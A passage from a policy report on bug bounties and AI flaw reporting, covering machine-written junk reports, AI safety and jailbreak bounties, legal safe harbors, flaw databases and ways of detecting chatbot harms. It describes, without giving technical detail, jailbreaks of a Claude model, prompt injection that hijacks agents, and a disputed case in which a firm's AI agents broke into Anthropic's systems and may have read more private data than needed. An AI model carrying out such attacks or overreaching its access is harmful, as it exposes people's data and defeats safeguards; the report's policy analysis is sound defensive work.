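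Attackers also seem to favor different flaws from the ones that outsiders report. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. All 37 Chromium flaws affected the public release, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported, and a larger share were of high severity. The samples are too small for firm conclusions, but the difference may be a reason for companies to pay more for the kinds of flaw that attackers use.

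*Does the Outsider Help?* found that companies that adopted a bug bounty went on to have more data breaches, except for highly risk-averse companies, which had fewer. According to the study, bounties attract malicious hackers as well as honest ones, which could explain the increase. Companies may also start a bounty when they already expect trouble, or become better at noticing breaches afterward. The evidence that bounties find flaws cheaply is therefore much better than the evidence that they reduce attacks.

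### The flood of machine-written reports

Triage staff could once judge a report partly by how well it was written, because a clear, detailed report usually came from someone who had done the work. Language models can now write clear, detailed reports about flaws that don't exist. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) describes a project that received seven reports in 16 hours, and another that received AI-generated screenshots of an interface it didn't have. Checking is still largely manual, and *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) notes that reviewers with different expertise often disagree about subtle flaws.

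The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer tool used on billions of devices. Historically, about 15% of its security reports were valid. In 2025 the share fell to 5%, while the number of reports reached a record, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). On the assumptions above, the lower share would triple the cost of checking reports for each valid flaw found. The maintainers tried stricter forms, software to detect AI-written text, and filtering by reputation, but none of these worked well. In January 2026 they stopped paying for reports.

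The number of reports didn't fall, but their quality recovered. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 16% were valid again by April, and that in October curl's maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". Ending the payments may have discouraged some people from sending junk. Better models probably also helped, since Linux kernel maintainers noticed a similar improvement.

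On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source bounty until 2027, because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google had complained in March about invented bugs in AI-generated reports. The program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Google kept its other bounties open and still accepts reports of attacks on the open-source projects' supply chain.

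Liu and colleagues looked beyond these famous cases and collected almost 121,000 bug reports sent to 101 open-source projects since the start of 2024. Most were ordinary bug reports rather than bounty claims. Two language models classified the reports, and reviewers settled any disagreements. The share with visible or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always say they used AI.

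Among AI-involved reports that maintainers had ruled on, the valid share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. A reported bug was more likely to be real when reporters used AI to reproduce or diagnose it, but not when they used AI to write the report. However, maintainers rejected 24% of the AI-generated demonstrations they examined, compared with 5% of other demonstrations.

### More flaws than anyone can fix

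As AI gets better at finding real flaws, the slowest step shifts from checking reports to repairing software. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. As with side effects, the count depends on how hard people look, so the increase doesn't mean that software became twice as bad in a year.

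Attackers are using about twice as many flaws as before, because the number of recorded flaws has doubled while the share that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, and some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic. In data from Atefi and colleagues, flaws in public releases took an average of 81 days to fix in Chromium and 74 in Firefox, even though both browsers' makers have large security teams. But a share as low as 4% suggests that many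 maintainers, often volunteers, can't keep up.

### Conditions for success

A bounty needs a clear test of whether a report is valid. The pharmacy's staff can check a report by changing the last digit of the web address and seeing whether a stranger's prescription appears. When Liu and colleagues reported 53 bugs that AI had found, they checked each claim and emphasized steps the maintainers could repeat. Maintainers accepted 70% of them, compared with 26% of reports in the larger dataset. A program could require a working demonstration and run it automatically before anyone reads the report. Validity is harder to test when the flaw is a chatbot's bad advice, although OpenAI now also pays for reports of some unsafe AI behavior, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

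Someone must also be able to fix the flaw. The Pentagon owned its websites and had engineers ready to repair them. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no time or duty to respond, and paying for more reports only adds to the backlog. If a government funds bounties for such software, it should also pay for repairs. Google already has a separate program that rewards patches, which it suggested to researchers when it paused its open-source bounty.

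The last condition is enough staff to sort the reports. Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week and receives 20, of which 15% are valid, so it finds three flaws. If the number of reports triples and the valid share falls to 5%, the reports still contain three real flaws, but the team will find only one of them on average and leave 40 reports unread each week.

A bounty program can limit the number of reports it receives by starting as a private program, which only invited researchers can join. Sridhar and Ng report that public programs attract 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. Zrahia and colleagues followed 86 programs that began as private and later opened to everyone. Activity jumped when the programs opened and soon fell, but it remained higher than if they had stayed private. Programs that opened later gained more. A new government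 program could therefore invite a few dozen proven researchers, measure how long each report takes to check, and open to the public once it has the staff to handle the reports.

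## Paying for reports of AI flaws

The pharmacy in the earlier example could check a report about its website by changing one digit in a web address. Suppose a customer reports that the pharmacy's chatbot told her she could safely stop taking her blood pressure pills. Staff ask the chatbot the same question and get sensible advice. They have to decide whether she found a real flaw, how much it is worth, and whether anyone can fix it.

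### Why unsafe behavior is hard to reward

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few failed attempts to reproduce a flaw are weak evidence against a report. A program could pay only for flaws that appear in at least half of attempts, but staff who test a flaw ten times and require it to appear at least five times would have a 38% chance of rejecting one whose true rate is 50%.

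One solution is to pay for statistical evidence of flaws. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* reports that organizers at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference paid testers who showed that a model violated a statement in its *model card*, the document that describes what the model is meant to do. Testers had to support the claim with a dataset of results, so one strange answer wasn't enough.

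People also disagree about how serious a flaw is. In 2026 Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used it to help find weaknesses in software. US officials then cut off access to the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the researchers' report, stressed that the work was narrow. A company will struggle to use a price table to set the reward for a finding if it can look narrow to an expert and still lead a government to shut down a product.

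Repairs are often partial. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that a model's weaknesses are harder to locate than a programmer's mistake because the model learns its behavior from data. A new filter may block the reported wording but miss a slightly different one. Google says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and gives this as a reason for not rewarding reports of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) disagree in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims may be true, since a company can block one class quickly and still face many others.

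Publishing a flaw after it has been fixed is also riskier with AI. An account of the flaw in the pharmacy's website does little harm once the site has been repaired, but a jailbreak that one company has blocked may still work on its competitors' products or on open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

### What the companies pay for

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026) sets out rules for rewarding reports of unsafe behavior that isn't a conventional security flaw. Most of the program concerns the behavior of agents. For example, it covers *prompt injection*, in which an attacker uses text to take control of someone else's agent. A separate program, described in *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty* (OpenAI, 2026), pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat the safeguards against biological misuse.

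The details about Anthropic and Google below come mainly from an Effective Altruism Forum essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

| | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI Bio Bounty | Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Google AI bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pays for** | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account controls | Universal jailbreaks for biology | New universal jailbreaks for biology | Harmful actions by AI products, leaks of users' data, model theft |
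| **Leaves out** | Jailbreaks | Other subjects | Other subjects | Jailbreaks and false answers |
| **Who may enter** | The public | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants and invited experts | The public |
| **Proof** | Plausible and material harm; prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time | Defeating a fixed set of biosafety challenges | Answers to a fixed set of harmful questions | A clear effect on security or privacy for the top categories |
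| **Top reward** | None given in the announcement | $50,000 | $35,000 | $20,000 |
| **Secrecy** | No secrecy agreement in the announcement | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisclosure agreement | Researchers may publish |

The two jailbreak bounties solve the problem of proof by setting the questions in advance. A tester wins by getting detailed answers to all of them, so staff don't have to argue about what counts as dangerous. But the programs pay nothing for reports of harms outside the list, such as a model encouraging someone to stop taking their medicine.

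Anthropic also runs an unpaid program for reporting jailbreaks that make Fable 5 help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure on Anthropic after the government suspended access to the model. They want the same terms for biology jailbreaks.

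Elsewhere, a person who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere useful to send it. Meta and SpaceXAI, like Google, exclude jailbreaks from their bounties. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Smaller companies often don't even have an address for reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws of any kind and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks.

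### Checking the critics' figures

The forum essay argues that the bounties are too narrow and pay too little. It reports that OpenAI's safety program had rewarded only six flaws, and that payments over the latest three months averaged $250, the program's minimum. The essay suggests this may be because OpenAI's systems are robust, because few people know about the program, or because OpenAI is rejecting reports to save money. Without a public record of rejected reports, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

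Some of the essay's other figures need correcting. It dates the program to July 2025, but OpenAI announced it on March 25, 2026. The essay also describes the biology bounty as a three-month program paying $25,000, but OpenAI changed it on July 9, and it now runs continuously and pays $50,000. If the essay was written before that change, the program announced in March had been open to the public for less than four months, and six rewards would be a less disappointing result. (OpenAI may have tested the program privately earlier.)

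The essay also applies the 50% rule to every report, while OpenAI's announcement applies it only to prompt injection and the data theft that can follow. The objection still holds for those reports. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page that 10,000 agents visit, and the instructions work 10% of the time, the attacker will take control of about 1,000 agents. OpenAI's rule would exclude this flaw because its success rate is below 50%. A better rule would multiply the success rate by the number of likely victims and the harm to each.

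Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more concerned about secrecy. Anthropic's paid program forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without the company's express consent, even after it has fixed them. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings. A tester who discovers that one jailbreak works on five companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the other four, or the government. Both critics have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper hunts for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for companies and governments, but the contract terms they quote support their point.

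Anthropic sets much shorter limits on secrecy when it finds flaws in other organizations' software. In November 2026 it cut its usual wait before publication from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). There is good reason to keep the full text of a biological jailbreak secret for longer, but much less reason to hide that someone found one, how serious it was, and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers publish at that level of detail after a repair or a set waiting period.

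The companies also grade the reports, usually by rules they don't publish. A company that advertises its strong safeguards has a reason to grade them low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose public grading rules and an appeal to an independent expert. Anthropic has already published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it wrote with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Advice from Britain's security agencies

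*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint piece by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI, considers how far the methods used for software flaws can be applied to AI. It distinguishes a *safeguard bypass bounty programme*, which pays for reports, from a *safeguard bypass disclosure programme*. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew on the NCSC's existing guide to disclosing vulnerabilities and on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan competition.

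The agencies broadly favor such programs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they think public reports could help keep safeguards effective after release and give researchers a reason to cooperate with companies. But they warn that sorting reports can be expensive, and that a program doesn't automatically make a model safer. A company should first have good basic security, look for weaknesses itself, and deal with what it finds, or it will pay outsiders to report flaws it could easily have found alone.

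The agencies advise defining success clearly and making each report easy to track and reproduce. Companies could track these reports with the same conversation codes as for reports of harm. The agencies leave hard questions open, including how much to pay, how to judge severity without knowing where someone will use the model, and how to handle a bypass that works on several companies' products.

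### Legal protection for testers

Trying to get harmful answers from a chatbot usually breaks its terms of use, so the company could ban or sue the tester. A tester may also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop bringing charges under that law for good-faith security research. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, testing whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice may not count as security research, though testing whether an attacker can steal data through it fairly clearly does.

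A *safe harbor* is a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith. HackerOne (2026) published a standard one for AI in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorized, refrain from suing testers, make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and support a tester if someone else brings a claim. HackerOne earns money from testing programs, so it benefits if more companies join, but the promises are still useful to testers.

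| What the tester risks | What a safe harbor like HackerOne's does | What the 2022 federal policy does |
|---|---|---|
| **Account ban** | Helps if the exceptions to the terms cover it | Nothing |
| **Lawsuit by the company** | Rules it out for good-faith testing | Nothing |
| **Lawsuit by another company** | Promises support, but can't stop the lawsuit | Nothing |
| **Federal hacking charge** | Helps show that the test was authorized | Protects security research; unclear for other AI research |
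| **Charge for possessing illegal images** | Nothing | Nothing |

The last risk is criminal prosecution, which testers may face if they check whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children. Possessing the resulting images can be a crime whatever the tester intended, and a company can't exempt testers from the criminal law.

Congress could close most of these gaps with a statute protecting anyone who tests a publicly available AI system, provided they do no more than necessary to prove a flaw, avoid other people's data, and report privately before publishing. A sensible law would authorize a few vetted organizations to run supervised tests for illegal images, since a general exemption would be easy to abuse.

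### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral, which had been working under Anthropic's bug bounty, said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the agents used weaknesses in other companies' business software that Anthropic relied on. Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026).

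Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about nearly everything else. The fullest account is a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). The agents reached meeting notes, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic said they did not reach customers' conversations, AI code or model weights. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules, and failing to describe everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to the minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's request, thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

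HackerOne's safe harbor would have left Cathedral partly exposed because it covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Some of the software belonged to other companies, which could have sued even if Anthropic had promised not to. Attackers commonly break in through other companies' software, and a safe harbor that excludes it discourages research on those attacks. A statute could cover a supplier's software when the tester enters through the customer's systems and promptly tells both companies.

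Anthropic's disclosure policy limits researchers to the steps "minimally required" to prove a flaw. Opening one salary record would probably have been enough to prove this one. The agents' logs should largely show whether Cathedral went further. An AI agent can open hundreds of files before a person looks at the first, so programs that allow agents should require a complete log and an automatic stop once the agent reaches private data.

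A neutral party also needs to read the log. Anthropic wrote the rules, owned the affected data, and judged whether Cathedral had complied. Cathedral sells AI security tools to governments and companies, so it gains from a dramatic finding. An independent referee could have ruled separately on whether the flaw was real and whether the testing was proper. A tester might then earn a reward for the flaw and lose part of it for reading too much data. This dispute was over an ordinary break-in, and both sides agree that the agents got in. A dispute over whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous would probably be harder to settle.

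### FLARE-AI's single report form

A tester who finds a flaw in several companies' products may have to fill in a different form for each. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed public disclosure. Most systems didn't collect details that developers said they needed, such as the model version and whether the person reporting the flaw used the model through a website or another company's app.

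FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can replace the separate ones. A report goes through these steps:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material?
2. If the answer to the last question is yes, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material.
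3. Otherwise it asks only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can use up to 30.
4. The software produces a report in a standard format that computers can read, and suggests who should receive it.
5. The reporter can download the report and do nothing more, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves. The reporter also decides who learns of the flaw. The customer in the pharmacy example could send one report to both the pharmacy and the developer of the model behind its chatbot.

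Longpre and colleagues changed confusing questions after security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found. They haven't yet measured whether the form produces more reports or faster repairs. It could also make it easier to send bad reports to many companies. If checking a report takes two hours of a $75-an-hour engineer's time, one false report sent to ten companies wastes $1,500. Recipients will need a way to share the work of checking. The CERT Coordination Center, which receives some reports through the form, could do part of this work, but the form doesn't provide payment for reporters or the people who check.

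### Two bills in Congress

H.R. 9333, from Representatives Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer, would create a national database of AI flaws. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), NIST would run a voluntary program with advice from CISA. NIST would agree on definitions, develop ways to rank flaws by severity, and build a new database or adapt an existing one. It could hand the database to a university or research institution, and would report to Congress within three years.

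The bill defines a flaw almost exactly as Longpre and colleagues do, as conditions or behaviors that allow a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition doesn't require harm or intent to harm, so the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice would count. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* describes a program for developers to report their own flaws, but the bill's text doesn't limit reporting to developers. It also provides no rewards, penalties or safe harbor. A similar bill cleared a House committee in September 2024, according to CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024).

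Senator Mark Warner introduced a broader bill in July 2026. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) emphasizes the testing it would require before release, but the bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), also covers reports about AI already in use. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and researchers could voluntarily tell NIST about confirmed or suspected incidents. An event would count as an incident if it materially increased the risk of harm, so near misses could qualify. NIST would publish selected cases in a database, after consulting the developer and removing the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named.

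Warner's bill would also have NIST and CISA adapt the main US vulnerability database and the CVE list to AI. The bill's definition of an AI vulnerability explicitly includes attacks that bypass a system's safety mechanisms, so a jailbreak could receive its own CVE number. The pharmacy chatbot's spontaneous bad advice would not fit that definition, because no attacker exploited a weakness, but it might qualify as a safety incident.

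The incident section would exempt submissions from public records laws and protect trade secrets. That may reassure companies, but it does little for testers who fear being sued over how they found a flaw. Another section is about whether AI vulnerabilities fit the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, through which federal agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. Researchers may hesitate to report a jailbreak if they think a spy agency might keep it secret. A reporting law should require the government to pass outside reports to the affected companies.

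Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### What a reward is worth

A $50,000 prize sounds generous, but most people who try for it will get nothing. Suppose a tester thinks 40 hours of work would give a 2% chance of winning. The expected pay is

0.02 × $50,000 ÷ 40 hours = $25 an hour

For a tester's expected pay to match the engineer's cost of $75 an hour, the prize would have to be $150,000 or the chance of winning 6%. The work is also risky, since a tester who made 25 such attempts, or 1,000 hours of work, would have a 60% chance of earning nothing.

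By contrast, an expert with a 50% chance of finding a universal jailbreak in ten hours would expect to earn $2,500 an hour. A large prize can therefore attract the few people who are very good at finding jailbreaks, as Google's higher rewards did for software bugs, and still be a bad deal for most others. If winners must sign an NDA, the prize doesn't help an academic whose career depends on publishing.

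The average reward at OpenAI's safety program is $250, which works out to $25 an hour if the tester needs ten hours and is certain of payment. People may still report flaws out of curiosity or concern, but a company shouldn't expect a reward this small to pay for careful statistical proof.

### Four ways for a government to help

| Design | How it works | Effect on the $25-an-hour tester | Main weakness |
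|---|---|---|---|
| **The state pays** | An agency rewards flaws in any company's product | The agency sets the prize, even where no company offers one | Taxpayers pay to find companies' mistakes |
| **The state matches** | An agency adds a dollar for each dollar a company pays | Expected pay doubles to $50 an hour | Companies still decide what to reward |
| **The state requires a program** | Large developers must accept and answer reports | Depends on the minimum terms | A company may comply on paper and reject almost everything |
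| **The state runs a clearinghouse** | One office receives reports, grades them and warns every affected company | One report could earn rewards from several companies | The office would hold a collection of dangerous methods |

Direct payment by a government agency would help most where companies refuse to pay. The agency could reward someone who reports a jailbreak of a Meta or SpaceXAI product, and would have no commercial reason to understate the flaw's severity. But it would depend on the developer to fix the flaw, whereas the Pentagon could repair the websites it paid hackers to attack. Companies might also cut their own bounties once public money was available. The agency could prevent this by charging the developer for each confirmed flaw.

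Matching the bounties that companies pay is cheaper for the government than running its own program, since the companies check the reports. Without conditions, however, matching would subsidize programs that OpenAI and Anthropic already have and pay nothing for jailbreaks at companies whose programs exclude them. The government could get better contracts for testers fairly cheaply by offering the money only to programs that limit secrecy to a fixed period and let testers warn other companies.

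A legal requirement would reach companies that have shown no interest in such reports. The most useful minimum is modest: a public address for reports, a reply from a person within a few days, a published grading scale, and a safe harbor for people who report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that some companies may prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later. A duty to reply would remove that choice. I think the law should not set reward amounts at first, because nobody yet knows what a good report should cost.

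The clearinghouse works best for flaws that affect several companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent one, with participating developers paying the rewards. It would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies about a flaw at the same time, give the companies a limited period to fix it, and then publish how many jailbreaks it received and how long the fixes took. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share safety information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but outsiders don't know how much they use this agreement. The clearinghouse would need strict security, and could delete the working details of a jailbreak once every affected company had tested its fix.

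These designs work well together. I would start with the duty to accept reports and a small clearinghouse, and spend public reward money only on severe flaws that affect several companies or that a developer refuses to reward.

A pilot could also pay experts for their testing time, whether or not they find a flaw. Suppose the clearinghouse invites 50 experts, pays each $2,000 for 40 hours of testing, and offers $50,000 for each universal jailbreak. If each expert has a 2% chance of success, the expected cost is $100,000 in fees and $50,000 in prizes. That $150,000 total equals the cost of Hack the Pentagon, though staff and security would be extra. Each expert would be guaranteed $50 an hour and would have to log every attempt, so that failures also provide evidence. If all 50 failed, the rule of three would put the chance that a similar expert could succeed in 40 hours below about 6%.

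## What each kind of evidence catches and misses

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and in one of every 100,000 it persuades someone to stop taking a medicine they need. That makes 1,000 cases a day in this invented example. The same fault can look different depending on how someone searches for it.

| Method | What it finds | What investigators learn |
|---|---|---|
| **Test with 10,000 representative prompts** | Probably nothing; about a 10% chance of at least one case | After a clean result, only that there are probably fewer than 30,000 cases a day |
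| **Reports**, if 1% of victims send one | 10 a day | The fault exists, and what it looks like |
| **Usage records**, searched by a classifier | 800 real cases a day among about 100,000 false alarms | Very little until someone checks the alarms |
| **Red-teaming or a bounty** | One or more conversations in which the chatbot gives the advice | The fault is possible |
| **Retest after an update**, with the same 10,000 prompts | Probably nothing, even if the update caused the fault | Very little |

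Reports are the quickest way to discover this fault. Ten arrive on the first day, whereas Kaur calculates that a test would need about 300,000 independent prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. But ten reports could come from 1,000 victims if few of them report, or from 20 if many do. Staff also have to notice these reports among all the other complaints.

If the test does find a case, the result can be misleading. One failure in 10,000 prompts gives an estimate of 10,000 cases a day, ten times the true number, with a 95% confidence interval of about 250 to 56,000. Red-teamers might make the chatbot fail in 5% of their attempts, but that rate applies to their prompts, not the public's.

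The methods are more useful together. If the ten people who reported the fault share their conversations, testers can run each one 1,000 times on both the current version and the previous version. If the current version fails 40 times per 1,000 and the previous version fails twice, the update is the likely cause.

### False alarms at scale

The classifier in this example catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other conversations. But almost all conversations are harmless, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones:

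Real cases flagged: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800

False alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only 0.8% of the alarms are real, so a reviewer would have to read about 126 to find a real one. The total number of alarms is also a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. If the harm doubled, the total would rise by less than 1%, from 100,800 to 101,600. An increase in the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.101% would raise the total by more than that.

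A second check makes the data usable. Suppose a slower, more expensive model reads only the flagged conversations and keeps 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. Staff then read a random sample of the conversations it kept.

| Stage | Conversations | Real cases | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 100,800 | 800 | 0.8% |
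| Kept by the second model | 1,720 | 720 | 42% |
| Random sample read by staff | 400 | 167 | 42% |

From this sample, staff can estimate that about 640 to 800 of the 1,720 conversations are real cases. The two stages keep 72% of real cases (0.8 × 0.9), so dividing by 0.72 gives a total of roughly 890 to 1,110 a day. If real cases doubled, 42% more conversations would remain after the second stage, which staff would easily notice.

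The 72% is the hardest figure to check, because nobody sees the missed cases. The first classifier misses 200 cases among 99.9 million unflagged conversations, or one in 500,000. If staff read 10,000 of these at random, they would have a 98% chance of finding none. Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling* for such rare failures. Staff would read more conversations from the groups most likely to contain the fault, such as those the classifier almost flagged, and then correct for the oversampling. The company can also test both stages on invented examples, but examples in English won't reveal whether both models miss the fault in Tagalog.

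Hospitals use a similar two-stage process to find harm in patients' records. Reviewers first look for triggers, such as an abnormal blood test or a transfusion, then read those records closely to decide whether the patient suffered an adverse event. Reviewers using one popular version of this method agreed 83% to 94% of the time, according to a review cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*. Because reviewers sometimes disagree, human checks also add some error.

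A company that only wants to find and fix faults can use a simpler process. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal health assistant whose developers reviewed live conversations every week for problems such as missed emergencies. They used the reviews to improve the system but did not calculate a failure rate from them, partly because clinicians had not confirmed the risk labels.

### Studies that compared methods on the same harms

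Hospitals provide some of the best comparisons, because researchers can find harm in patients' records and then check whether anyone reported it. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) examined 498 adverse events that a review had found in 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any of the hospitals' four reporting systems, which were for staff reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims. Only one event appeared in both a staff report and a patient's complaint, and staff tended to report more preventable events than patients did.

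American hospitals did better in a later study, but still missed many cases of harm. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* checked whether hospitals had recorded harm found by reviewers for the US health department's inspector general. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of the 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Staff most often left out an event because they hadn't considered it harm.

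According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, hospitals had recorded 94 events. The rules required them to report 15 of these to outside bodies, but they reported only five. An AI regulator that relied on mandatory reports could likewise miss harms that staff don't recognize, that the rules don't cover, or that the company fails to report as required.

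Record reviews also miss harm that nobody writes down. Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues (2008), in *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice*, tried five methods in two medical practices. They found 68 events, none of them through more than one method. A patient survey found the most, including complaints about breaches of confidentiality. But the lack of overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers checked the records of only 150 of 4,095 patients. Even if the records contained all 20 events the doctors had reported, a sample that small would have missed all of them almost half the time.

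The best method also depends on the harm. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* compared when two sources would have linked Vioxx to heart attacks. European health records crossed the threshold for a signal in the third quarter of 2000. Reports in VigiBase crossed it in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. About 93% of the reported heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterward. Even allowing up to a year to get the data, the health records could have given a warning about three years earlier, though the analysis of those records didn't adjust for differences between patients.

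Reports can reveal a possible harm quickly. US officials paused use of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine about six weeks after authorizing it, following six reports of an unusual combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021, *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*). *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends using reports for rare events that are typically caused by drugs, and health records for events that are common even without drugs.

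Williams and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how often OpenAI's models would produce forbidden content: replaying ordinary conversations with the new model, and testing it on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among categories whose real rate changed by at least half, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts, which is little better than chance. Difficult prompts can still be useful for finding failures, but they were bad at predicting whether failures would become more common.

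Replaying conversations was more accurate than simply assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it was closer for 8. When the researchers replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. A government without access to company logs could therefore make rough forecasts, at least for ordinary chat.

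### Which method suits which harm

| Type of harm | What is likely to reveal it first | What can establish the cause | What can measure how often it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rare accident**, such as dangerous medical advice | Reports, if the harm is striking and follows quickly | Repeating the conversation with parts of the product switched off; medical records for the injury | Two-stage review of usage records |
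| **Slow harm**, such as dependence on a chatbot | Surveys and records that follow the same users for months | An experiment that randomly gives users different versions | Repeated surveys of a representative sample |
| **Deliberate misuse** | Red-teaming or a bounty; company logs if an attack has begun | Logs combined with a criminal investigation | Nothing reliable; logs give a minimum |
| **Fault after an update** | An automated retest, if it covers the fault; otherwise reports | Running the same conversations on the old and new versions | Usage records for each version |
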